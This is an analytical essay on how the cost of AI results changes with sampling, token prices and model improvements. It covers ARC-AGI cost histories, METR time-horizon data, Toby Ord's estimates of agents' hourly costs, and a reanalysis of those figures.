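Because results depend so much on the budget, McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report a curve of performance against the amount of computing used, rather than a single score. The high end of the curve shows what rich actors could do, and the low end shows what people with little money could do. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown also argues for such curves and wants developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic high spending.

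### Training a better model or sampling a weaker one

A developer that wants more successes can train a better model or run the existing one more often. If $10 million of extra training would cut the cost of a success from $200 to $20, the developer would recover that money after about 56,000 successes. Someone who wants a single success would never pay for the training, but can benefit once the developer releases the better model.

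Brown and colleagues compared Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, giving each the same amount of computing. On MATH and on school mathematics problems, many attempts with the small model always gave higher coverage than fewer attempts with the large one. On CodeContests, the large model was almost always better. Extra attempts are a good substitute for a bigger model when the small one already has a reasonable chance of success on each attempt, but not when that chance, *p*, is very low.

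*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) puts both kinds of spending into one equation. If *C* is the computing used in training and *Q* the share of problems solved within *k* attempts, the equation can take the form

−ln *Q* = *A* × *C*^*α* × *k*^(*β* + *δ* ln *C*)

The exponent on *k* contains *C*, so the value of extra attempts depends on how much training the model has had. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, models with more training gained more from extra attempts. This is consistent with McFadyen's finding that newer models gain less from splitting a budget, because splitting shortens each attempt, while every attempt added on HumanEval is full length.

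The trade-off also affects regulation, since some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. If inference could replace training without limit, people could get around such rules by running a smaller model for longer. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares the best models' scores at different token counts and finds that the returns from using more tokens diminish and then level off, so inference can replace training only up to a point.

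### Logarithmic cost axes

Charts of these results usually have a logarithmic cost axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by the same number, often ten. Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that these charts can mislead because a straight line looks like steady progress even though each gain of the same size costs several times as much as the last.

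On SWE-bench Lite, for example, going from one attempt to five added about 20 points per tenfold increase in spending, and going from five to 250 added about 16, so the results form a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart. But the cost of each additional bug solved rose about 30-fold, from about $0.21 for the 41 added in the first step to about $6.70 for the 79 added in the second. AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, needed an even larger increase in attempts to improve. It solved over 15% of problems with 1,000 attempts each and over 30% with a million, according to figures quoted in a note on measuring ability by METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models.

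Ord considers such rising costs typical of brute force, and notes that OpenAI's first charts for its reasoning models looked much like those in *Large Language Monkeys*. His main example of a hidden expense was o3's record on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which cost about $3,000 a task by an early estimate and presumably about $30,000 after a revision reported in Ord (2025). Ord later found that longer reasoning in Claude Sonnet 3.7 follows the same pattern, with scores on hard mathematics problems rising linearly with the logarithm of the token count.

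Ord sees only a modest improvement in a method that shifts the curve to the left, making every score cheaper by the same factor. He would consider a steeper curve, or one that levels off at a higher score, a bigger improvement. But a leftward shift every year matters a great deal to someone on a fixed budget. If a tenfold increase in spending adds 16 to 20 points and prices fall tenfold a year, the same money buys 16 to 20 more points each year without a better model, until the curve levels off. If prices fall fivefold a year, it buys 11 to 14 more.

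### When prices fall and success rates rise

Better models usually arrive along with lower prices, and the two effects multiply. If *c* is the price of an attempt and *h* the cost of checking it, the average cost of a success is

(*c* + *h*) ÷ *p*

With *h* = 0, this is the cost-of-pass. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 0.5% of the time. The table shows the effect of cutting the price to $0.20, first alone and then with a rise in *p* to 5%. The lower rows add a person who charges $10 to check each attempt.

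| | At the start | Lower price only | Lower price and better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Average number of attempts | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Price per attempt | $1 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| AI cost per success | $200 | $40 | $4 |
| Checking cost per success | $2,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
| Total | $2,200 | $2,040 | $204 |

Without the checker, the cost of a success falls 50-fold, from $200 to $4, although the price of an attempt falls only fivefold, as does the token price if attempts stay the same length. The cost of heavy sampling can therefore fall much faster than token prices, though little extra gain remains as *p* approaches 100%. Better models can cut the number of attempts at most 200-fold if *p* starts at 0.5%, and at most 10% if it starts at 90%.

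The numbers are invented, but models do sometimes become cheaper and better together. GPT-6.2 Sol costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol did in September 2026 and scores higher on the Intelligence Index. No index measures how *p* has changed for a particular hard task. A new model may raise *p* tenfold, or it may leave *p* unchanged, especially if the task is unlike anything in the model's training.

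Checking costs $2,000 both before and after the price cut, because its cost depends only on the number of attempts. It falls to $200 when the better model needs a tenth as many attempts. With checking included, the total cost drops about 11-fold rather than 50-fold, and nearly all of what remains is the checker's pay.

An automatic filter can remove much of this expense even if it is too unreliable to replace the person. The verifier from the earlier example accepts every correct attempt and 1% of wrong ones. At the start, about three of the 200 attempts pass it, so the person checks only those and the total falls from $2,200 to about $230. With the better model and the lower price, the total with the filter is about $16, provided the filter works as well on the new model's mistakes.

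Some attempts cost more than their tokens and checking. METR recommends counting every expense, including any experiments a task requires. A failed chemical synthesis uses up materials, and a failed attack on a live network can alert its defenders, who may then prevent the other 199 attempts.

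## Expensive results followed over time

The average rates of decline pool many scores, so they don't show how the cost of one expensive record changes. That requires following a single result from the day a company first achieves it until others can repeat it cheaply. The best-documented case is o3's record on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which Toby Ord used as an example of a hidden expense.

In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. An answer counts only if the whole grid is right. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs the test and has released three versions. It publishes some puzzles, tests commercial models on a semi-private set, and keeps a private set for the final scoring of its yearly contest.

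### 1,024 attempts at a puzzle

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results of an unreleased preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested the model with 6 samples per puzzle and with 1,024. The model scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private puzzles with 6 samples and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had reached 5% earlier that year.

The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens and the larger one 5.7 billion. Both used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the model made more attempts in the larger run but didn't reason for longer in each one. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* describes this kind of sampling as a loop that ends in a vote or another form of consensus. OpenAI has not published how o3 chose among its attempts. François Chollet, who devised the test, presumed that a second model judged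 them.

The smaller run cost $2,680 and the larger one $456,000, according to ARC Prize's current figures. The larger run solved about 12 more puzzles, at a cost of roughly $38,000 for each additional one. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

### Three prices for one run

OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize priced its tokens as if they came from another model. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the original cost of the 6-sample run on the 400 public puzzles as $6,677. That run used 111 million tokens, so the price was $60 per million. ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a far more expensive model, in March 2025 and to that of o3-pro in December 2025. The table shows what the tokens that o3 used on the semi-private puzzles would cost at each price.

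| Price in use from | Per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 samples | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

In April 2025, Ord found that the first change in o3's price had been a tenfold increase, although many people had replied to Ord's first criticism of its cost that the price would quickly come down. A second change then reversed most of the increase. Neither change came from the model, which used the same number of tokens throughout.

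ARC Prize's table still mixes two of the prices. It lists the 6-sample run on the public puzzles at $167 per puzzle, which matches o1-pro's price. At o3-pro's price, the run would cost $22 per puzzle.

### Two cents for the same score

For some months, no model on sale matched the preview's results. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model that used less computing for each answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize warned that these were probably the easier puzzles, and a later, complete run scored 60.8%.

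By December 2025, OpenAI had become more efficient with GPT-5.2 Pro. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* calls the improvement stark, noting that a score of 88% had cost roughly $4,500 a puzzle a year earlier. In July 2026, DeepSeek released a small open-weight model that scored 89.0% for $0.02 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
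|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 |
| June 2025 | o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, maximum effort | 89.0% | $0.02 |

With 100 puzzles, the standard error on a score near 88% is about 3 points, so the scores in the first and last rows are effectively equal. Between those rows, the cost fell about 228,000-fold in a little over 19 months. That is about 2,100× a year, or between 1,800× and 7,400× depending on which of the three prices for o3 is used.

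These rates are far above the 5× to 13× a year that benchmark studies support, mostly because of OpenAI's 1,024 samples. Measured from the 6-sample run, the cost fell about 1,300-fold, or roughly 90× a year, close to the 75× that Roodman and Bye found for newly reached scores. The extra samples account for the remaining factor of 170. DeepSeek's model reached the higher score without them, so that part of the cost disappeared once a model could solve the puzzles in a few attempts, instead of shrinking gradually with the price of tokens.

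Some of the fall in cost may come from models' familiarity with the puzzles. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think named the right colour for each number in its reasoning. ARC Prize (2025) took this as a strong sign that the model's training data contained many ARC puzzles. It believes such familiarity raises scores on the first two versions of the test but doesn't know by how much. The comparison with the o3 preview is still at least partly fair, because OpenAI had trained that model on 75% of the public training puzzles.

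### The second version and the grand prize

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as its predecessor but harder puzzles. Claude Opus 4 was the best commercial model in ARC Prize's June comparison, scoring 8.6%. In the results that followed, a second expensive method lost its advantage.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
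| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, maximum effort | 61.4% | $0.04 |

Poetiq, an AI company, used what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop, in which a program has the model propose solutions, checks them for errors, and gives the results back to the model to improve on. The program can find errors because each puzzle includes example pairs, and a rule that fails on them must be wrong. Poetiq's loop added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score and multiplied its cost by 38. Less than eight months later, DeepSeek's model scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro with the loop, at about 1/775 of the cost.

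In December 2026, ARC Prize awarded its ARC-AGI-2 grand prize, which required a score of at least 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% on the private set, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes the award as the first ARC-AGI grand prize.

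The contest rules keep the cost low. Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, entries run without internet access, so they can't call a commercial model, and winners have to publish their code. The rules don't give the exact computing limit, which was to be specified at the contest's launch. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a budget for contest entries of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. If that budget applied in 2026, anyone can now repeat Chen's result for $50 or less. The budget covers only the final run, and contestants may have spent far more to develop and train their systems.

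### Cheap solvers that do one thing

A low price for solving ARC puzzles is not a low price for general reasoning. Some of the cheapest solvers can do nothing else:

- The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, compared with hundreds of billions in many language models. It improves its answer in up to 16 steps and scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% on ARC-AGI-2.
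- Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small network that reached 44% on the public puzzles after an hour and a half of training from scratch on one consumer graphics card. It learns from the examples in the very puzzles it has to solve, with the answers hidden.
- AlexNot, which Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, present, has no neural network at all. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and it scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each.

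AlexNot costs less than 1/5,000 as much per puzzle as the 2025 contest winner, which scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. But AlexNot's search depends on patterns that Case and Danger built in for grid puzzles, and they made a separate version to find equations in scientific data. If a solver can pass a test by using patterns built in for it, the lowest cost on record is a poor guide to what it would cost to have an AI do other work.

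Poetiq's result is harder to classify because the model is general but the software around it is specific to the test. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq reached 75% with GPT-5.2, above the human average of 60%. It also reports that one observer doubted whether the method would transfer to real problems. ARC Prize considers the refinement software it has seen specific to one domain, though it expects more general versions to follow.

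DeepSeek V4 Flash is a general language model, so its two-cent result is better evidence that reasoning has become cheap. But the result covers only one kind of puzzle, and ARC Prize lists no score for the model on ARC-AGI-3. That version, released in March 2026, puts an agent in an unfamiliar game where it has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000 for the semi-private set. A strong result on the newer test was still expensive about five weeks after the cost of solving static puzzles had fallen to a few cents.

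Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can improve without more spending. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard software and 100% with an adapter that lets it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8% to 97.5% in the same way. Once someone has written such an adapter, others can get the gain without paying to develop it themselves.

### Olympiad gold

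The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students must prove their answers to six problems. AI laboratories' own systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and open-weight models later did the same. ARC Prize cites the 2025 gold medal to support its claim that reasoning systems can reliably automate a type of task if the underlying model knows enough about the subject and the task provides a signal that a program can check.

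An Olympiad proof is much harder to check than an answer to an ARC puzzle because it can't be tested on examples. A system that writes many proofs therefore also has to judge them, and the judging can cost more than the writing. If a system writes 64 proofs for each problem and has a model check each proof 64 times, it makes 4,160 calls per problem, and 98% of them are checks. At 20,000 output tokens per call, each problem takes about 83 million tokens.

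Generating 500 million tokens for all six problems would cost about $250 at GPT-6 Luna's price of $0.50 per million output tokens, and about $20,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why releasing an open-weight model with a gold-medal score doesn't mean everyone can afford to repeat the result. An individual with a single graphics card could need months to generate that many tokens, while a company with racks of chips could do it in hours.

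### Results that took fleets of agents

In 2026, AI companies achieved some results at a far larger scale than 1,024 samples. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents and 88 hours, and its executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in 21 hours of searching DNA databases.

The enzyme search took about 20,000 agent-hours, compared with 880,000 for the proof. OpenAI's agents each wrote roughly 150,000 output tokens an hour. If Anthropic's agents wrote at the same rate, they produced about 3 billion tokens, which would cost around $120,000 at $40 per million. This is a guess at the order of magnitude, since agents that mostly wait for database searches write much less. It also leaves out input tokens and any laboratory work. But it suggests that a well-funded small group could already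 pay for a search of that size, while the proof was too expensive for almost everyone.

The output of the Navier–Stokes run would cost $6.5 million at list price. After two years, the same output would cost about $38,000 if prices fell 13× a year, or $260,000 if they fell 5× a year. This assumes that a later, cheaper model could do the same work with the same number of tokens. A better model might need far fewer tokens, as happened with ARC-AGI-1, and a small model might never find the proof.

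Running the problem again in a few years won't reliably measure this fall in cost. OpenAI has published the proof, so later models may have been trained on it, in which case their runs wouldn't show what it costs to discover one. The closest thing to a repetition came in November 2026, when Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can break down even without an outside force. That result is stronger, and expert mathematicians took part in the work, so it isn't a cheaper run of the same task.

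Faisal also mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, that Alpöge produced with Claude. One person working with an AI model can therefore get a result of the highest importance. However, Alpöge works at Anthropic, which can run Claude at cost and in any quantity, so an outsider could have paid a very different amount.

A discovery also differs from a puzzle score because other people don't need to repeat it to benefit from it. Once OpenAI had paid for the proof, everyone else could read it for free. The same would be true of a dangerous discovery, such as a flaw in widely used software, if the first group to find it published the details. The cost of running the AI again matters most when each task is new, such as breaking into a particular network.

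### Which results get a history

The ARC-AGI record is so complete because the test is famous, which is also a reason to doubt that it is typical. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. In 2026, the contests on the second and third versions drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries, with nearly $1 million in prizes. The four largest American AI companies have all reported ARC-AGI scores when announcing new models. Most tasks get far less effort, so their costs probably fall more slowly.

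Famous records also tend to start from an inflated price. In December 2024, OpenAI wanted the highest possible score and spent about 170 times the price of a 6-sample run to gain 12 points. Any later model that reached the same 87.5% with a few attempts was bound to look very cheap by comparison. A more careful buyer would have stopped at 6 samples, so their saving since then is about 170 times smaller.

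A third bias comes from results that nobody repeats. Suppose companies publish ten expensive results in one year, and within two years other people repeat three at a thousandth of the cost. A collection of case histories would contain only those three and suggest that costs typically fall 1,000-fold. The other seven might have become just as cheap without anyone checking, or they might cost as much as ever. People may have tried and failed to repeat some of them, but people seldom report failures.

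The missing cases are probably not random. ARC Prize points out that collecting knowledge of a field and building verifiers is expensive, specialised work, and that many problems AI could in principle automate still cost more to solve than society will pay. People repeat results on puzzles, mathematics and programming because a program can mark the answers for almost nothing. A result that needs a laboratory to confirm it, like the discovery of an enzyme, is much less likely to be repeated cheaply, even if the AI's share of the work becomes almost free.

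For dangerous tasks, the bias could go either way. No public contest rewards thousands of teams for making these tasks cheaper, so their cost should fall more slowly. But anyone who finds a cheaper method has good reason to keep it secret, so the publicly known price could stay high long after some people have started paying less.

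## Cost records of AI agents at the limit of their ability

Single records give an incomplete picture of costs because people mostly follow up the famous ones. METR tests many models on one broad set of tasks, and its data can show what AI agents cost at the limit of their ability. Two analyses of those data differ on whether the newest abilities are becoming harder to afford.

### How long a task an agent can do

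A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure at METR. To find the length of a task, METR usually pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve of this kind to the results:

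*P*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

*P* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which that chance is one half, and *β* sets how sharply the chance falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps on the tasks with mixed results, and it may help on some that GPT-5 always failed, since an agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt would still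 fail six times in a row more than half the time.

In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, meaning the longest task they could do half the time was about that long. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At that pace, horizons become ten times longer each year.

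### Ord's estimate of the hourly cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked what agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. If time horizons and costs both triple in a year, an agent's hourly cost stays the same fraction of a human wage. If costs grow faster than time horizons, the newest abilities become less competitive with human labour, and the METR trend shows what is possible rather than what anyone would pay for.

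METR couldn't answer the question with its total spending on each model. It keeps an agent running until performance stops improving, and sometimes spends many times more than the agent needed to get there. But METR had published a chart of how the horizons of several models grew as the spending limit per task rose. From this chart Ord calculated

hourly cost = spending limit per task ÷ time horizon at that limit

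Every model's curve rose steeply at first and then flattened. Ord called the point where the hourly cost is lowest the "sweet spot". Below it, doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon, and above it each extra dollar adds less to the horizon. He put the saturation point, where the plateau roughly begins, at the budget where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He admitted that the choice of 10% is somewhat arbitrary.

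Sweet-spot costs ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3. These costs differed a hundredfold, while the models' horizons differed only about 15-fold. The models cost far more near their limits. Grok 4's cost rose from $0.40 to $13 an hour by the start of its final plateau. The table also shows the spending limits that Ord's hourly figures imply for the two OpenAI models, and includes a human engineer for comparison.

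| | Task length | Cost per hour of task | Spending per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
| Human engineer | 1.5 hours | $120 | $180 |

GPT-5 cost about 25 times as much to run on tasks that were 2.7 times as long. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost nearly three times as much as an engineer and failed half the time.

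Models with longer horizons also cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concluded that METR's trend comes partly from growth in spending that can't continue, and that practical use of agents will fall further and further behind the trend.

Ord doubted some of his own figures. OpenAI's reasoning models looked surprisingly expensive compared with those of Anthropic and xAI, and METR seemed to have estimated their prices from o1, an expensive older model. He thought the true costs might be several times lower. If they were five times lower, o3 would cost $70 an hour at its limit, well below the engineer's rate. The correction would also weaken the trend, because o3 and GPT-5 had long horizons and the highest costs. A later METR chart that uses tokens instead of dollars supports Ord's suspicion,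 since it shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others, though models with longer horizons still tended to use more tokens. Ord also did not plot hourly cost against release date, which would have directly tested whether it was rising.

### What the successful runs cost

METR also publishes data on its individual runs, including token counts for most of them. A 2026 reanalysis priced each of these runs and compared it with the human cost of the same task. For each model, it used completed tasks close to the model's horizon, between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long. The typical successful run cost about 3% of what a person would have cost, and this percentage did not rise from one frontier model to the next. If a person costs $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60 for each hour the person would have needed.

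Successful runs on longer tasks were cheaper, relative to the cost of a human doing the same work, than successful runs on short ones. This is probably because the few long tasks a model can finish tend to be the ones that are easy for it.

The reanalysis then tested how much progress would slow if users refused to spend more than a set fraction of the human cost. For each task length, it estimated the probability that a model succeeds and the probability that a success stays within the limit. The affordable horizon is the longest task length for which the product of the two is at least 50%. For example, if a model succeeds on 70% of tasks of some length, and 80% of those successes are within the limit, the product is 56%, so that length meets the threshold. A tight limit shortened each model's affordable horizon modestly, but the horizon still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether users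 would spend up to 1/32 of the human cost, a quarter of it, or any amount.

### Spending limits and actual bills

The two analyses differ so much because Ord divided a spending limit by a horizon, and most runs cost much less than the limit. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but on METR's chart GPT-5 needs a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range.

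The horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of every length, so successes on long tasks also raise it. METR's chart counts a run as a failure if it hasn't finished when it reaches its spending limit. Increasing GPT-5's limit above $10 mainly lets it finish tasks that take a person 4 to 16 hours, and those successes raise the fitted horizon from about 2 hours towards 3.5. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

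For example, suppose an agent always costs $1 for each hour of human work. It needs a $4 limit to finish the four-hour tasks it can do, and counting those successes, its horizon is 1.6 hours. Dividing $4 by 1.6 gives $2.50 an hour, two and a half times the true cost. Real tasks of the same length also vary widely in cost, and the limit has to cover the expensive ones. Across the models in the reanalysis, this kind of calculation overstated the median hourly cost of successful runs by a factor of 9 to 64. Because the error varies so much between models, it can also create a false trend or hide a real one.

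The reanalysis is better evidence of what agents cost. Ord's curves are still useful for showing how quickly returns diminish when someone pushes one model beyond the range where it works well, as heavy sampling does.

The 3% figure has weaknesses of its own, some of which make agents look too cheap:

- It leaves out failed runs. At the horizon there is one failure for every success, so if failures cost the same as successes, the real figure is 6%. If they cost ten times as much, it is 33%. When the reanalysis counted failures, o1-preview, o1 and o3 became noticeably more expensive, but most other models hardly changed and the trend stayed flat.
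- Models may succeed mainly on the tasks that happen to be cheap for them. At the horizon where models succeed 80% of the time, which leaves less room for this, costs were still well below human cost.
- The human times may be too long. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, and METR thinks someone already familiar with the project would be faster.

Other limitations affect the figure in either direction. METR's data give only a total token count for each run, so the reanalysis assumed that half were input and half output. Agents mostly reread cached text, so that assumption probably overstates their cost. The prices came from a reseller, OpenRouter, which listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's own price. The software around the models also varied between tests.

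*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) measured how much errors in the human times could affect the results. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 3% could be as low as about 1.3% or as high as about 7%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The flat trend in relative cost is therefore more reliable than the 3% figure.

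If each attempt costs 3% as much as hiring a person, about 33 attempts cost the same as the hire. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts costs about 30 times as much per success as a person who can do the job. An ordinary employer wouldn't pay that, but a criminal who can't hire an expert, or doesn't dare to, might.

### Longer tasks and higher spending on the same task

The cost of running an agent can rise because it takes on larger tasks or because it spends more on tasks of the same size. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a February 2026 essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that only the second kind of increase brings AI closer to costing more than human labour. The essay illustrates this with invented data and says that most of the progress in 2025 was probably of the first kind. The reanalysis of METR's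 runs supports that view. If agents stay at 3% of human cost while their horizons grow tenfold a year, the cost of a task at the horizon also grows tenfold a year.

Benchmarks with a fixed set of questions are a clearer test, because the tasks can't get bigger. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and the mock AIME rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as token prices mostly fell. This can happen when newer models use many more tokens. If tokens get ten times cheaper but the next record takes a hundred times as many, it costs ten times as much as the last.

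The MIT group compared the yearly rise in scores with and without an adjustment for cost to see how much of the progress came with higher spending. Among models on the cost-performance frontier, the adjustment cut the rise on GPQA Diamond by about half, from 1.30 to 0.68 logits a year. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. The adjustment reduced the rise by only about 15% on the mock AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified. The group suggests that reinforcement learning contributed more to the gains on those two tests, without directly making each run more expensive.

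The result for GPQA Diamond depends on the choice of models. Among the seven that set a new record, the adjustment made no difference, though seven is too few to separate the effect of spending from that of time. Expensive models also differ from cheap ones in ways other than cost, so the "half" is an association and may not be the effect of spending itself.

So Ord was right that part of the progress at the frontier comes from spending more on the same work. The effect is strong on science questions but weak on software, which makes up most of METR's tasks.

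### New abilities start expensive and then get cheap

In Epoch AI's February 2026 reply to Ord, Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first but expects the cost of each to fall 5× to 10× a year afterwards. Ord's cost analysis can't show such a fall, because every model in it was among the best when it was released.

METR's time horizon is roughly the best performance a model can reach at any reasonable price, whereas Denain fixes a level of performance and tracks the lowest price of reaching it. METR pointed out in a July 2026 note that the first kind of measure has no clear value if performance keeps rising with the budget, and that the second is defined only for models that can reach the chosen score.

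The table shows how the two trends combine if horizons grow tenfold a year, tasks of a new length cost $3.60 per hour of human work when agents can first do them, and the cost of those tasks then falls tenfold a year.

| Human time for the task | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $3.60 | $0.36 | $0.04 |
| 10 hours | not yet possible | $36 | $3.60 |
| 100 hours | not yet possible | not yet possible | $360 |

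Someone who always wants the longest possible task done pays $3.60, then $36, then $360, while the cost of the same one-hour job falls each year.

If the hourly cost of the newest tasks tripled each year, as Ord feared it might, the 100-hour task would start at $3,240 instead of $360 and take about eleven months to fall to $360. Each further year of progress would add almost six months to this wait. Horizons at the limit would still double every 3.6 months, but horizons at a constant share of human cost would double only every 5.3 months, about two-thirds as fast. The test with spending limits showed almost no such slowdown in METR's data.

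Another reason Ord expects expensive launches is that reinforcement learning seems to improve models little for the compute it uses. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference raised the score on AIME from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate, a gain of 60 points takes nearly two successive 100-fold increases in training, or about 10,000 times as much. If reinforcement learning is that inefficient, developers would have to get more of each new ability from inference, and users would pay for that inference on every task.

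Denain considers this estimate fragile. OpenAI left the numbers off the charts' cost axes, and the slopes come from only a few data points. The slope also depends heavily on the training method. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, scores rose more than twice as steeply with a better method. When OpenAI built o1 and o3, reinforcement learning was still a small part of the training cost, so the company had little reason to make it efficient.

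### Cost records from the second half of 2026

Neither analysis of METR's data covers the agents of late 2026, some of which are very expensive to run. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports the cost of running agents on a set of long command-line tasks. The full set cost about $285 ($3.71 per task) with Hunyuan hy4, a cheap model from the Chinese company Tencent, and about $30,581 (roughly $400 per task) with GPT-6 Astra, which solved the most tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the next-best results at about a sixth of Astra's cost. Astra's tokens cost at most 2.5 times as much as Sol's, so Astra must also have used more tokens or a more expensive mix of them.

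At $120 an hour, $400 pays for a little over three hours of an engineer's time, so it is a low price for a task that would take a person a week. But most of the money went on tasks that the agents never solved and on the last hour of the runs. Failures therefore add more to the cost here than they did for most models in the reanalysis of METR's older runs. A user with little money could stop each run early and give up the occasional late success. Cheap models also came closer to solving the tasks than their pass rates suggest. When near-misses counted as passes, the open-weight Kimi K3 joined the cost-performance frontier.

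In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which a person and the agent would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent is the better buy only below that amount. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that people need about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed.

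METR then gave agents up to $10,000 per run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The best expenditure horizon was around $3,000. People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest.

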